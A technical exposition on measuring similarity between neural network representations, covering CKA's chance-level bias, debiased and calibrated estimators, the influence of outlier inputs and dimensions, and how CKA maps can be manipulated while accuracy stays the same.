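Take two activation matrices X and Y with n rows and p columns, and fill both with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The two have nothing in common. Linear CKA divides ‖YᵀX‖²_F by ‖XᵀX‖_F‖YᵀY‖_F, and the expected size of each part gives its approximate value:

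1. Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products of independent numbers. Its mean is 0, but its expected square is n. With p² entries, the numerator is about p²n.
2. Each of the p diagonal entries of XᵀX is a sum of n squares, with an expected square of n² + 2n. The other p(p − 1) entries have an expected square of n. Together they give ‖XᵀX‖²_F ≈ pn(n + p + 1).
3. YᵀY has the same expected size, so the denominator is also about pn(n + p + 1).

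Dividing gives

CKA ≈ p / (n + p + 1)

Centring changes the chance level only by replacing n, the number of inputs, with n − 1. The chance level is about 0.5 with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and 0.98 with 100 inputs and 4,096 neurons. It is higher in the second case because all inputs lie almost equally far apart in a very wide random layer, so any two such layers have nearly the same geometry.

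The inflation also affects related networks. Suppose each neuron of Y has a correlation of ρ with its counterpart in X and is otherwise unrelated to X. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be ρ². For n inputs, the same calculation as above gives about b + (1 − b)ρ², where b is the chance level. For ρ = 0.5, 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons per layer, the score is 0.62 instead of 0.25. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the score approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the value of ρ.

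Trained layers usually have a lower chance level than this, because a few directions hold much of their variance. The average linear CKA over all reorderings of the rows of Y is exactly √(γ_X γ_Y)/(n − 1), where γ is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions that share the variance. Two layers of 4,096 neurons with a participation ratio of 10 have a chance level of 0.10 with 100 inputs, rather than 0.98. In the two-network example, the chance level for networks A and B with four inputs is 0.41.

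Canonical correlation and regression have higher chance levels than CKA because they fit weights to the data. For random layers, both have an expected score of p/(n − 1), as given earlier for canonical correlation, so they reach 1 once p is at least n − 1. The table compares chance levels for random matrices of equal width.

| Measure | n = 1,000, p = 100 | n = 1,000, p = 1,000 | n = 100, p = 4,096 |
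|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Regression R² on the fitted inputs | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, PWCCA also approached its maximum once the width reached the number of inputs. SVCCA hardly changed with width, because they kept a small, fixed number of components. RSA with a rank correlation stayed near zero. Procrustes similarity and CKA both rose with width.

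### Removing the bias from CKA

The expected numerator, p²n, comes entirely from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of an input's activations, about p in each network, so the n products of matching diagonal entries add up to about p²n. The products of matching off-diagonal entries average zero. An input's similarity to itself therefore raises the score without showing how the networks relate different inputs.

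The unbiased HSIC estimator that Le Song and colleagues published in 2012, which Nguyen and colleagues used for their batches, leaves out these terms. It also corrects for a smaller bias, which arises because centring estimates the average activation from the same inputs. An equivalent calculation gives debiased CKA in three steps:

1. Compute the two Gram matrices and set their diagonals to zero.
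2. From every other entry, subtract the sum of its row and the sum of its column, each divided by n − 2. Then add the sum of the whole matrix divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Leave the diagonals at zero.
3. Take the cosine between the two resulting tables.

Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1, whereas ordinary CKA cannot fall below 0. For A and the network with columns 3u₃ and u₂, ordinary CKA is 0.01 but debiased CKA is −0.66, because inputs 1 and 2 are close together in A and far apart in the other network. Over all 24 ways of ordering the four inputs in one network while keeping the other fixed, the debiased score averages exactly zero. Small negative scores are therefore normal for unrelated networks. For wide random matrices, the score has a standard deviation of about √2/n around zero, where n is the number of inputs, which is 0.014 for 100 inputs.

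In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 neurons. The formula for unequal widths, √(p₁/(n + p₁ + 1)) · √(p₂/(n + p₂ + 1)), gives an expected ordinary CKA of 0.07 at 10 neurons and 0.71 at 250,000. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout.

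The researchers then compared two image classifiers with human brain recordings. Ordinary CKA was almost as high after they shuffled the order of the images in the brain data, so most of the score did not depend on how the brain responded to particular images. Debiased CKA fell to zero after shuffling. With the correct order, it was slightly positive for fMRI and reproduced a known pattern, in which early visual areas match lower network layers and later areas match higher ones. It showed no similarity for magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head, though the researchers suspect noise in their data was the cause.

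The size of a brain region can also distort such comparisons. In these data, the primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average and the left fusiform face area had 112. With 720 images, if both regions contained only noise, ordinary CKA with any given network layer would be about twice as high for the larger region.

### When the neurons are also a sample

Brain recordings usually include only a small fraction of a region's neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA then underestimates the similarity of the full populations. The denominator, which compares each population with itself, includes the product of every neuron with itself. The numerator has no such terms, because its neurons come from two different populations. If both populations have participation ratio γ and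 the experimenter records Q neurons from each, the expected score is approximately the true CKA multiplied by

1 / (1 + (γ − 1)/Q)

The formula assumes that all neurons have the same variance. For two perfectly aligned populations with a participation ratio of 300, recording 200 neurons from each gives a score of 0.40. More inputs would not raise the score, because the shortfall depends on the number of neurons.

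Chun and colleagues' estimator leaves out the products of neurons with themselves as well as of inputs with themselves. In simulations, it recovered the true CKA of 1 even from small samples of neurons. A slight bias remains because CKA is a ratio of estimates, but averaging the HSIC values over repeated trials before dividing reduces this bias.

This correction is less suitable for comparing two artificial layers, where researchers can record every neuron. Gröger and colleagues tested it on simulated layers that shared a weak signal. The score it produced stayed near its maximum at all widths, while debiased CKA and their own corrected score agreed on much lower values. Chun and colleagues treat the recorded neurons as a random sample and estimate the similarity of the larger populations they came from, whereas debiased CKA measures the similarity of the recorded neurons themselves.

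### Testing fitted maps on new inputs

For regression, the simplest remedy is to fit the map on some inputs and score it on others. If a researcher uses 100 random neurons to predict an unrelated network and fits the map on 800 inputs, R² is about 0.13 on those inputs and about −0.14 on new ones. The negative score means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average, because the fitted weights only add noise. A penalty on large weights reduces this noise, provided the researcher chooses its strength without using the test inputs.

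The same method works for canonical correlations and rotations. The researcher finds the directions or the rotation on one part of the probe set and measures the correlation or the remaining distance on another, independent part. If neighbouring frames of a film fall on both sides of the split, a map that overfits the training frames can still score well on the test frames.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling the inputs

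The randomization test described for RDMs provides a chance level for any other measure too, because shuffling the rows of Y breaks the link between the two networks but preserves the geometry of each. Gröger and colleagues turn this into a calibrated score:

1. Compute the score s with the correct pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
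3. Pool all the scores, including s, and find the threshold τ below which about 95% of them lie.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

The calibrated score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for any score that chance could plausibly explain. In the earlier example, with a true CKA of 0.25 and a measured value of 0.62, the threshold is about 0.50 and the calibrated score is about 0.25. Subtracting the threshold without the division would give 0.12.

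As with RDMs, the four inputs of the two-network example are too few for a significant result. The test also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the probe set contains many frames from each of several films, for example, the shuffling has to preserve these groups.

Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score, so calibration must also account for this selection. If each of 100 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of exceeding its threshold, the probability that at least one does is over 99%. Neighbouring layers are not independent, which weakens the effect, but deeper networks still have more chances to produce a high score.

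Gröger and colleagues correct for selecting the highest score among many pairs of layers. They apply the same shuffle to all layers of one network, recompute the whole table of scores and record its maximum. Repeating this gives a chance distribution for the maximum. In simulations with unrelated networks, the highest raw score rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. Calibrating the maximum fixed this problem, but calibrating each pair of layers separately did not.

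### Which claims of convergence survive

Gröger and colleagues then re-examined the evidence that vision and language models become more similar as they improve. They followed the procedure of Huh and colleagues, using 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models, and taking the highest score over all layers. The widest layers had eight times as many neurons as inputs. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models. The Procrustes figures come from a subset with only one family of vision models.

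| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance under both global and neighbour measures. Vision and language models therefore share some global structure, but Gröger and colleagues find little evidence that it increases with capability. Neighbour similarity still increases with capability. They also computed RBF CKA with a very small bandwidth, which compares the distances between close inputs. The raw scores were near 1, but the calibrated scores were near 0. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, and call this the Aristotelian Representation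 Hypothesis, after Plato's student. Video models showed the same pattern, though the trend was clear only for the larger ones.

Debiased CKA still had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration, even though it already corrects for width. The search over layers may explain much of this. After calibration, linear CKA keeps a moderate correlation of 0.45 while debiased CKA shows none, which is harder to interpret. A probe set of 1,024 inputs is also small for the widest layers, where the chance level can be so high that it leaves little room for a trend. Larger probe sets would test global convergence better, but they could also weaken the claim about neighbours, since Koepke and colleagues found much less overlap when they drew neighbours from millions of candidates.

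### Noise in the training data

Noise in the training data changes the networks themselves, whereas a small probe set changes only the estimate of their similarity. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) trained identical networks on separate datasets with the same underlying rule but independent noise. It measured their similarity with conditional copula entropy, which quantifies how much knowing that two inputs are nearest neighbours in one network reduces the uncertainty about the rank of their distance in the other.

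For linear networks with one hidden layer, they derived the result exactly under simplifying assumptions. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and SNR the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. The correlation between the two learned representations is

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1

ρ = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1

Less noise always makes the networks more similar, but more training data can make them less similar. At an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.36 for α = 0.5, falls to 0 at α = 1 and rises to 0.83 for α = 2. At α = 1, the network can only just fit every training example exactly, so the noise has its largest effect on the weights, and two networks trained on different noise are uncorrelated.

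In simulations, the similarity between networks with ReLU units also reached a minimum near the point where the networks could just fit their training data, though it did not fall to zero. Image classifiers trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10 behaved the same way, and replacing some labels with random ones made them less similar. Umar and Laio did not use CKA or SVCCA, which they consider unsuitable for strongly curved representations, so it is unknown whether those scores would follow the same pattern. Their results still suggest caution when comparing groups of networks trained on different amounts of data, because similarity can fall as the amount of data grows.

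### The choice of probe set

Shuffling tests whether two networks are related at all, but a relation can come from the inputs. If two photographs are nearly identical, almost any network will place them close together, even an untrained one. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) treats the similarity of the inputs as a confounder and removes it before the comparison:

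1. Apply the same kernel to the raw inputs, such as the pixels, to get an input Gram matrix.
2. Use a linear model to predict each network's Gram matrix from the input Gram matrix.
3. Subtract the prediction and convert what remains into a valid kernel matrix.
4. Compute CKA from the two adjusted matrices.

For RSA, the method uses Euclidean distances between the raw inputs. A linear model was enough in tests with a residual network on CIFAR-10, especially for early layers.

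This correction can change the score greatly. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 of the two-network example are bright images, inputs 3 and 4 are dark ones, and the images differ in no other measured way. The input Gram matrix then follows u₁, as do the large components of A and B. Removing the u₁ component leaves only u₂ in A and u₃ in B, and CKA drops from 0.99 to 0. Whether this is an improvement depends on the study's purpose. Both networks represent brightness, so it should count in a study of which information they preserve, but not in a study of what they learned beyond the pixels. The correction also removes only the input similarity that the chosen kernel detects.

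Even after such a correction, the score describes the networks' responses to one set of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) tested how well such scores carry over between datasets, using 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. The researchers computed linear CKA between all pairs of models on each dataset, then correlated these scores between datasets. The average correlation was 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), so the order of the pairs was largely stable but far from fixed. The scores themselves varied more, especially for moderately similar pairs.

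The models' training objective affected the consistency of scores across datasets more than their architecture or size did. Scores were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent between supervised classifiers and models trained on images with text. The researchers suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, which may not occur in another dataset. Medical images and photographs of aircraft gave rankings that differed from those of most other datasets. A ranking based on ImageNet therefore may not hold for medical scans, and a general claim about two models needs probe sets from several domains.

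### What to report with a score

A linear CKA of 0.62 could come from two networks with a true similarity of 0.25 or from two unrelated networks. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the number of inputs, the width of both layers and the chance level of the score, computed from shuffled inputs. Researchers should also name the estimator, because ordinary and debiased CKA can differ by 0.5 or more on the same data. If they searched over layers, they should state how many pairs they compared and run the same search on the shuffled data. For a fitted map, they should report the score on held-out inputs.

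The report should also state the source of the probe set and any filtering or grouping of the inputs. Repeating the comparison on random subsets of different sizes is a quick further check. If the score keeps falling as the subsets grow, the probe set is still too small. The 2025 comparison of vision models found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset as large as ImageNet, but wider layers or more varied data may need more.

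## Why a few directions or inputs can decide the score

A larger probe set reduces the effects of chance, but it doesn't change how much weight a measure gives to each direction of activation space. Linear CKA depends so heavily on the directions with the most variance that most of a layer can change with little effect on the score. A few inputs with very large activations can create these high-variance directions, so they can also decide the score.

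### Replacing one principal component with noise

Cloos and colleagues derived how much each component matters by changing one at a time. Take a layer X = USVᵀ, with squared singular values λᵢ. Replace the column of U for component k with random noise, scaled so that the component keeps its variance, and compare the new layer with the original. With many inputs, the noise is almost at right angles to every column of U. This has two consequences:

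1. In the spectral formula for CKA, the inner product ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩ is 1 when an unchanged component meets itself and about 0 for all other pairs. The numerator therefore loses λₖ², while the denominator stays the same.
2. In the formula for NBS, the matrix SUᵀU′S is nearly diagonal, with λᵢ for each unchanged component and 0 for component k. Its nuclear norm therefore loses λₖ.

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

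NBS ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σᵢ λᵢ

The loss in CKA grows with the square of the component's variance, while the loss in NBS is proportional to the variance itself. The angular Procrustes score, 1 − 2 arccos(NBS)/π, is more sensitive to small components. For a small loss ε in NBS, arccos(1 − ε) is about √(2ε), so the angular score drops in proportion to the square root of the component's variance. For the same reason, taking the arccosine of CKA makes small losses proportional to the variance instead of its square. In recordings from five experiments on monkeys, the CKA and NBS scores closely followed these formulas.

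In the two-network example, network B is network A with its second component replaced by an unrelated pattern of equal variance. The formulas give losses of 1/82 for CKA, 1/10 for NBS and 0.29 for the angular Procrustes score, the same as those found earlier.

A more realistic example is a layer with 100 components whose variances are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100. The table shows how far each score falls below 1 after the replacement, ignoring chance correlations.

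| Components replaced | Share of variance | CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 19% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 10th | 1.9% | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 100th | 0.19% | 0.00006 | 0.0019 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 11th to 100th | 44% | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Replacing 90 of the 100 components, with 44% of the variance, still leaves CKA at 0.95.

Canonical correlation has the opposite problem, because it weights all components equally. Suppose the last 50 components are noise that differs between training runs. They hold only 13% of the variance but reduce mean CCA to 0.5, while CKA stays at 0.99. CKA is the better measure in this case, but if those 50 components instead held information that only one network had, CKA would barely reflect the difference.

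### One outlying input shared by two networks

Suppose that two networks give unrelated 10-neuron representations of 1,000 inputs, with every activation drawn independently from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. By the formula in the previous section, their expected CKA is 10/1,011, or about 0.01. Now give one of the inputs activations of length 100 in both networks. A typical input has a length of √10, or about 3.2, so this one is about 32 times as long. Its direction can differ between the networks, because CKA ignores rotations. The new score follows in three steps:

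1. The ordinary inputs contribute about 10² × 1,000 = 100,000 to ‖YᵀX‖²_F. The outlier contributes 100⁴ = 100,000,000, so the numerator is about 100.1 million.
2. The ordinary inputs give XᵀX a value of about 1,000 along each of its ten directions, and the outlier adds 10,000 along its own. The squared Frobenius norm is about 11,000² + 9 × 1,000² = 130 million, plus 0.1 million from chance correlations. YᵀY has the same expected size.
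3. CKA is therefore about 100.1/130.1 = 0.77.

The other 999 inputs remain unrelated. An outlier 21 times as long as a typical input would already raise the score to 0.5. The same calculation for other measures gives very different results:

| Measure | Without the outlier | With the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of squared distances | 0 | 0.999 |
| Linear CKA | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| NBS | 0.08 | 0.54 |
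| Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10, rows scaled to length one | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Debiased CKA | 0 | 0 |

The outlier distorts the correlation between distances most because it takes part in 999 of the 499,500 pairs, and those distances are about 500 times as large as the others in both networks. Debiased CKA stays near zero because it leaves out each input's similarity to itself, which is all that the networks share here. But two outliers that point in the same direction within each network raise debiased CKA to about 0.80, because their similarity to each other lies off the diagonal of the similarity matrix and is therefore included.

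Outliers can also hide similarity. If two networks have identical representations except that each has one outlier of length 100, on a different input, their CKA is about 0.08 instead of 1.

### Block structure in large image classifiers

Both effects occur in trained networks. Nguyen and colleagues found long runs of similar layers in their largest residual networks. These runs form a large square in a heatmap of CKA scores, which they called the block structure. It appeared when a network was large relative to its training set, and narrower networks developed it when trained on less data. The high scores come from the dominant principal component of these layers, and removing it nearly eliminated the block. As this component's share of the variance approaches 1, CKA approaches the squared cosine between the two layers' first components.

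It was unclear whether this component reflected anything in the data. Every training run of a large network produced a block, but blocks from different runs were highly dissimilar, even though layers outside them showed some similarity. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, looked for the inputs responsible by measuring each test image's position along the first component. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images also had activation vectors with unusually large norms, and within a run they looked alike. In one run of a 164-layer network they had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same architecture they had white ones.

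Nguyen and colleagues eliminated the block in all three runs they examined by removing the most dominant 10% of images. In one run, removing 1% was enough. They then filled whole images with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. These plain images produced even larger activations than the originals, but only in the network that had responded to that colour. This is good evidence that background colour itself causes the large activations.

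Blocks agree within a network because all their layers share the same outlying images, as in the example that scored 0.77. Separate runs have different outlying images, so their blocks disagree, as in the example that scored 0.08. The researchers' debiased estimate could not prevent these images from dominating the score, because each network had several of them with activations in similar directions. A low CKA between two such networks therefore doesn't show that they represent most images differently.

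### Outlier dimensions in language models

In language models, a single neuron can dominate a similarity score. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied cosine similarity between tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. A cosine is a sum with one term per neuron, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), so they could calculate each neuron's share. In two late layers of XLNet, one neuron out of 768 contributed over 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. In the final layer, that neuron had a mean activation of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

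A large constant activation raises all cosines but has no effect on CKA or Euclidean distances because centring removes it, whereas a large variance remains after centring. To separate the two, Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the cosines still varied in the same way after they deleted the dominant neurons. When they deleted one neuron from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variation in the original ones. The figure was 2.8% for XLNet's final layer and 23% for GPT-2's with three neurons deleted. Euclidean distance gave similar results.

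These neurons often respond strongly to full stops or to the first token of a text, so outlying neurons and outlying inputs can coincide. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the first token's activations in standard GPT-2 models are typically almost ten times as long as those of other tokens. If a probe set contains every token of many 128-token texts, first-token activations that long would account for about 44% of the total squared length. First tokens can also make different layers look alike. *OrthoRank* (2025) found that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the direction of the "sink" token, an early token that receives much of the model's attention, stays almost fixed across later layers while other tokens keep changing.

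Newer measurements show variance that is less concentrated. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest neuron held about 9% of the variance on average across models (range 1% to 17%), and the top five held about 19%. Even 9% can strongly affect CKA, because CKA squares the variances. Suppose the largest neuron is uncorrelated with the others, and the remaining 91% of the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions. The neuron contributes 0.09² = 0.0081 to the sum of squares, and the other directions contribute 0.0083 in total. Replacing that neuron with noise would therefore roughly halve the score.

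Dominant dimensions can also make a model look unlike all others. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports rank correlations of only 0.17 to 0.25 between the cosine-distance table of the base Gemma-3 1B and those of eleven other models, including its own instruction-tuned version. The paper attributes this to cosines so close together that noise determines their order, and warns against reading the scores as a real difference in how the model represents emotions. That explanation is plausible, but low scores alone can't distinguish it from a real difference. Repeating the comparison with centred and standardized activations would help.

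### Are high-variance directions the important ones?

Defenders of CKA can argue that it gives most weight to the right directions. Kornblith and colleagues found that separately trained networks share mainly their largest components, and Morcos and colleagues found that the least stable directions were probably noise. The block structure also gave some information about redundancy. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer, accuracy improved little inside the block, which fits their finding that some of its layers were redundant.

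However, the dominant component in these networks differed between training runs and wasn't needed for accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever a layer's first component held more than 20% of the variance. The block disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. A 218-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 74.1% to 75.1%. Networks trained with the penalty were also more similar across runs. The researchers caution that the penalty may have affected accuracy in other ways, so the gain doesn't prove that the dominant component was harmful.

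Evidence from language models is mixed on whether networks use the dimensions that dominate similarity scores. Timkey and van Schijndel set single neurons to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities of words changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the neurons that dominated the cosines had almost no effect. The mismatch between a neuron's influence on the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which removing outlier dimensions from BERT harmed the model. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that such dimensions serve to favour frequent words. A dimension can have a function and still receive far too much weight in a similarity score. High variance in a direction is therefore a reason to test whether the network uses it, and removing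 the direction tests this more directly than the similarity score does.

### Remedies and their costs

Standardizing, which divides each neuron's centred activations by their standard deviation, worked best of the corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel tried. It made cosines between words agree better with human similarity ratings in almost all layers, and removed the apparent decline in agreement in the final layers. But standardizing amplifies neurons that barely respond and, like batch normalization, depends on the neuron axes. It lowers the CKA between A and B from 0.99 to 0.5, but leaves it at 0.99 if we first rotate both networks' activations by 45 degrees. Standardizing also does little to reduce the influence of an outlying input whose length is spread over many neurons.

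Removing the largest principal components avoids the dependence on axes, but it can delete what the networks have in common, such as u₁ in A and B. It is also hard to choose how many components to remove. With the top seven removed, the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa agreed poorly with human ratings, although removing only one worked better for RoBERTa. Partial whitening is less drastic, but the researcher still has to choose the parameter α, and smaller values give more weight to noise.

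Trimming removes outlying inputs from both activation matrices. It brings the score in the shared-outlier example back to 0.01, and it gave the clearest results for the block structure. However, the trimmed score leaves out the inputs to which the networks respond most strongly. Dominant inputs also differ between networks, so trimming each pair separately would give every comparison a different probe set. One solution is to remove the inputs that are dominant in any of the networks from all comparisons, and to report the scores with and without them. A milder option is winsorizing, which caps extreme values instead of removing inputs. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* capped the activations of the five highest-variance neurons at three standard deviations from their means.

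Scaling every row to length one also removes the effect of a single input with very large activations, but it amplifies inputs that barely activate the layer. It doesn't remove the effect of a group of dominant inputs that share a direction. Nguyen and colleagues found that a cosine kernel still separated such a group from the remaining images.

An RBF kernel limits how far apart two inputs can be. With the bandwidth set to the median distance, the outlier's squared distance from an ordinary input falls from about 500 times the median squared distance in the original space to about 2.5 times the median squared distance in the kernel's space. With a wide bandwidth, this limit has little effect because the kernel behaves like the linear one. The blocks were weaker with RBF kernels, but dominant images still influenced the scores because the kernel placed them far from all other images, including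 each other.

Neighbour-based kernels go further and use only each input's k nearest neighbours. Manifold-approximated kernel alignment, which Islam and colleagues propose, also scales each input's weights to the same total so that no input can dominate. In a 50-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the block was much fainter with this measure and disappeared in the later layers. However, the score doesn't reflect how distant groups of inputs relate to each other. Ordinary CKA also outperformed this measure on the language tasks of the *ReSi* benchmark, so local measures aren't always better.

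Before choosing a remedy, a researcher can check whether a few directions or inputs dominate. They can compute the largest component's share of Σλᵢ² to see how much CKA depends on it, and each input's share of the total squared length to find outliers. For language models, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) also tracks how often the same neuron is the largest outlier across layers, and whether its activation is larger on the first token than on the others. If removing one neuron or 1% of the inputs changes the score substantially, the original score mainly reflects that neuron or those inputs.

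## Changing the score without changing the function

If a few inputs or directions can determine a similarity score, anyone who can alter them can also control the score. Researchers have lowered the score between networks that give nearly the same answers, and raised it between brain recordings and artificial data that lacks information present in the recordings.

### Moving some of the inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived how far a simple edit can lower linear CKA. Take a centred activation matrix X and leave a share ρ of the inputs in place. Move all the others by the same distance c in the same direction v. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the edited version approaches

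ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √γ

Here m is the mean activation of the inputs that stayed, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of an input's activations, and γ is the participation ratio of X. Their proof expands every inner product, but a shorter route gives the same limit:

1. After centring, the edited matrix is X + c·zvᵀ, where the column z has one value for the inputs that moved and another for those that stayed.
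2. For large c, the second term dominates and the Gram matrix is approximately c²zzᵀ. It records only which inputs moved.
3. The cosine between this matrix and XXᵀ is zᵀXXᵀz / (‖z‖²‖XXᵀ‖_F), which equals the expression above.

The limit is low unless the original layer already separated the moved inputs from the rest along a direction of high variance. For example, if a layer maps each of ten equally common classes to a single point, with all points equally far apart, the limit of CKA when one class is moved is 1/3. Shrinking all activations equally doesn't change the limit, because the formula contains a ratio of squared lengths. This weakens Davari and colleagues' argument that the limit is usually low because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps activations small.

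A linear classifier with weights w separates two classes by comparing w·x with a threshold. If v is at right angles to w, moving x by cv changes no prediction or margin, because w·(x + cv) = w·x. With ten classes and a layer of 64 neurons, at least 54 dimensions are at right angles to all the class weights.

In the two-network example, the label depends only on neuron 2 of network A. Moving inputs 1 and 3, which have the label +1, by 10 units along neuron 1 lowers the CKA with the original representation to 0.18, and larger moves bring it towards 0.11. The same readout still recovers the label perfectly.

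Davari and colleagues first tested the effect on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two unit cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with a narrow gap between the cubes, and moved one cube in a random direction. Linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. RBF CKA fell similarly when the bandwidth was the median distance or half of it. When the bandwidth was a fifth of the median distance, RBF CKA did not change, because the kernel then responds only to close pairs, which the move preserves.

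They then took the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with activations for 10,000 training images. They moved the activations of one class at a time without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly dropped to about 0, although a single linear classifier could still classify both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image also lowered CKA sharply, but only at much larger distances.

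These edits change the geometry by altering the distances between moved and unmoved inputs, so a lower CKA score is appropriate. But the low score does not show that the two versions support different classifications.

### Training a network to show a chosen CKA map

Many studies present a CKA map, a table of the scores between all pairs of layers in a network. Davari and colleagues trained networks to produce maps of their choice:

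1. Train a network normally and record its accuracy.
2. Choose a target map T.
3. Continue training with two losses. One penalizes differences from the original network's outputs. The other is λ Σ ln cosh(Mᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ), which penalizes differences between the current map M and the target.
4. Adjust λ after each step. If validation accuracy has fallen by more than a set tolerance, multiply λ by 0.8. Otherwise divide it by 0.8.

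They used three kinds of target: high similarity between the first and last layers, high similarity between all layers, and low similarity between all layers. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy in per cent and RBF bandwidths as multiples of the median distance.

| Network | Original | First and last similar | All similar | All dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
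| Convolutional, RBF 0.2 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Convolutional, RBF 0.4 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Convolutional, RBF 0.8 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Vision transformer | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

Raising the scores reduced accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Lowering them sometimes reduced it more, by 3.5 points for the vision transformer and 4.2 for one of the RBF kernels. The researchers also made the convolutional network's map resemble drawings of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

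Davari and colleagues also trained residual networks of two, four and five times the normal width to produce the same layer-similarity map as the normal-width network. The structures previously reported as typical of wide networks disappeared, while accuracy changed from 93.9% to 93.3%, 93.7% to 94.1% and 93.7% to 93.2%, respectively. The altered maps persisted on microscope images of lymph nodes, which the networks had not been trained on. A wide network's accuracy therefore does not depend on the similarity between its layers.

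The training used the unbiased estimate of CKA, so debiasing does not protect against this kind of manipulation. The researchers plotted the first two principal components of the last hidden layer in the convolutional network trained to make all layers similar. Part of one class had moved far away from all other images, although the loss had no term for this separation. If the same images stand apart in every layer, they can dominate every Gram matrix and make the layers look alike, which would explain the high scores.

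Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the function stayed the same, because two networks with 85.5% accuracy can misclassify different images. The loss on outputs makes large differences less likely. The convolutional networks also had nearly the same average accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, at 66.0% before and 65.5% to 66.0% after.

### Large activity that later layers ignore

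The simplest way to lower CKA without changing the network's output is to add neurons with large activations and outgoing weights of zero. For example, adding a third neuron with activations 10u₃ to network A lowers its CKA with the original to 0.09.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a general bound on linear CKA between one network and a second that contains the same activations, possibly rotated, plus many neurons of unrelated noise. If the first network's activations on n inputs occupy k dimensions, CKA falls to at most about √(k/n) as the noise grows. With 10 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, this bound is 0.03, roughly the chance level for comparing the first network with pure noise, even though the second network contains everything in the first. If all the noise is in a single neuron, the expected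 limit is lower, about 0.0003.

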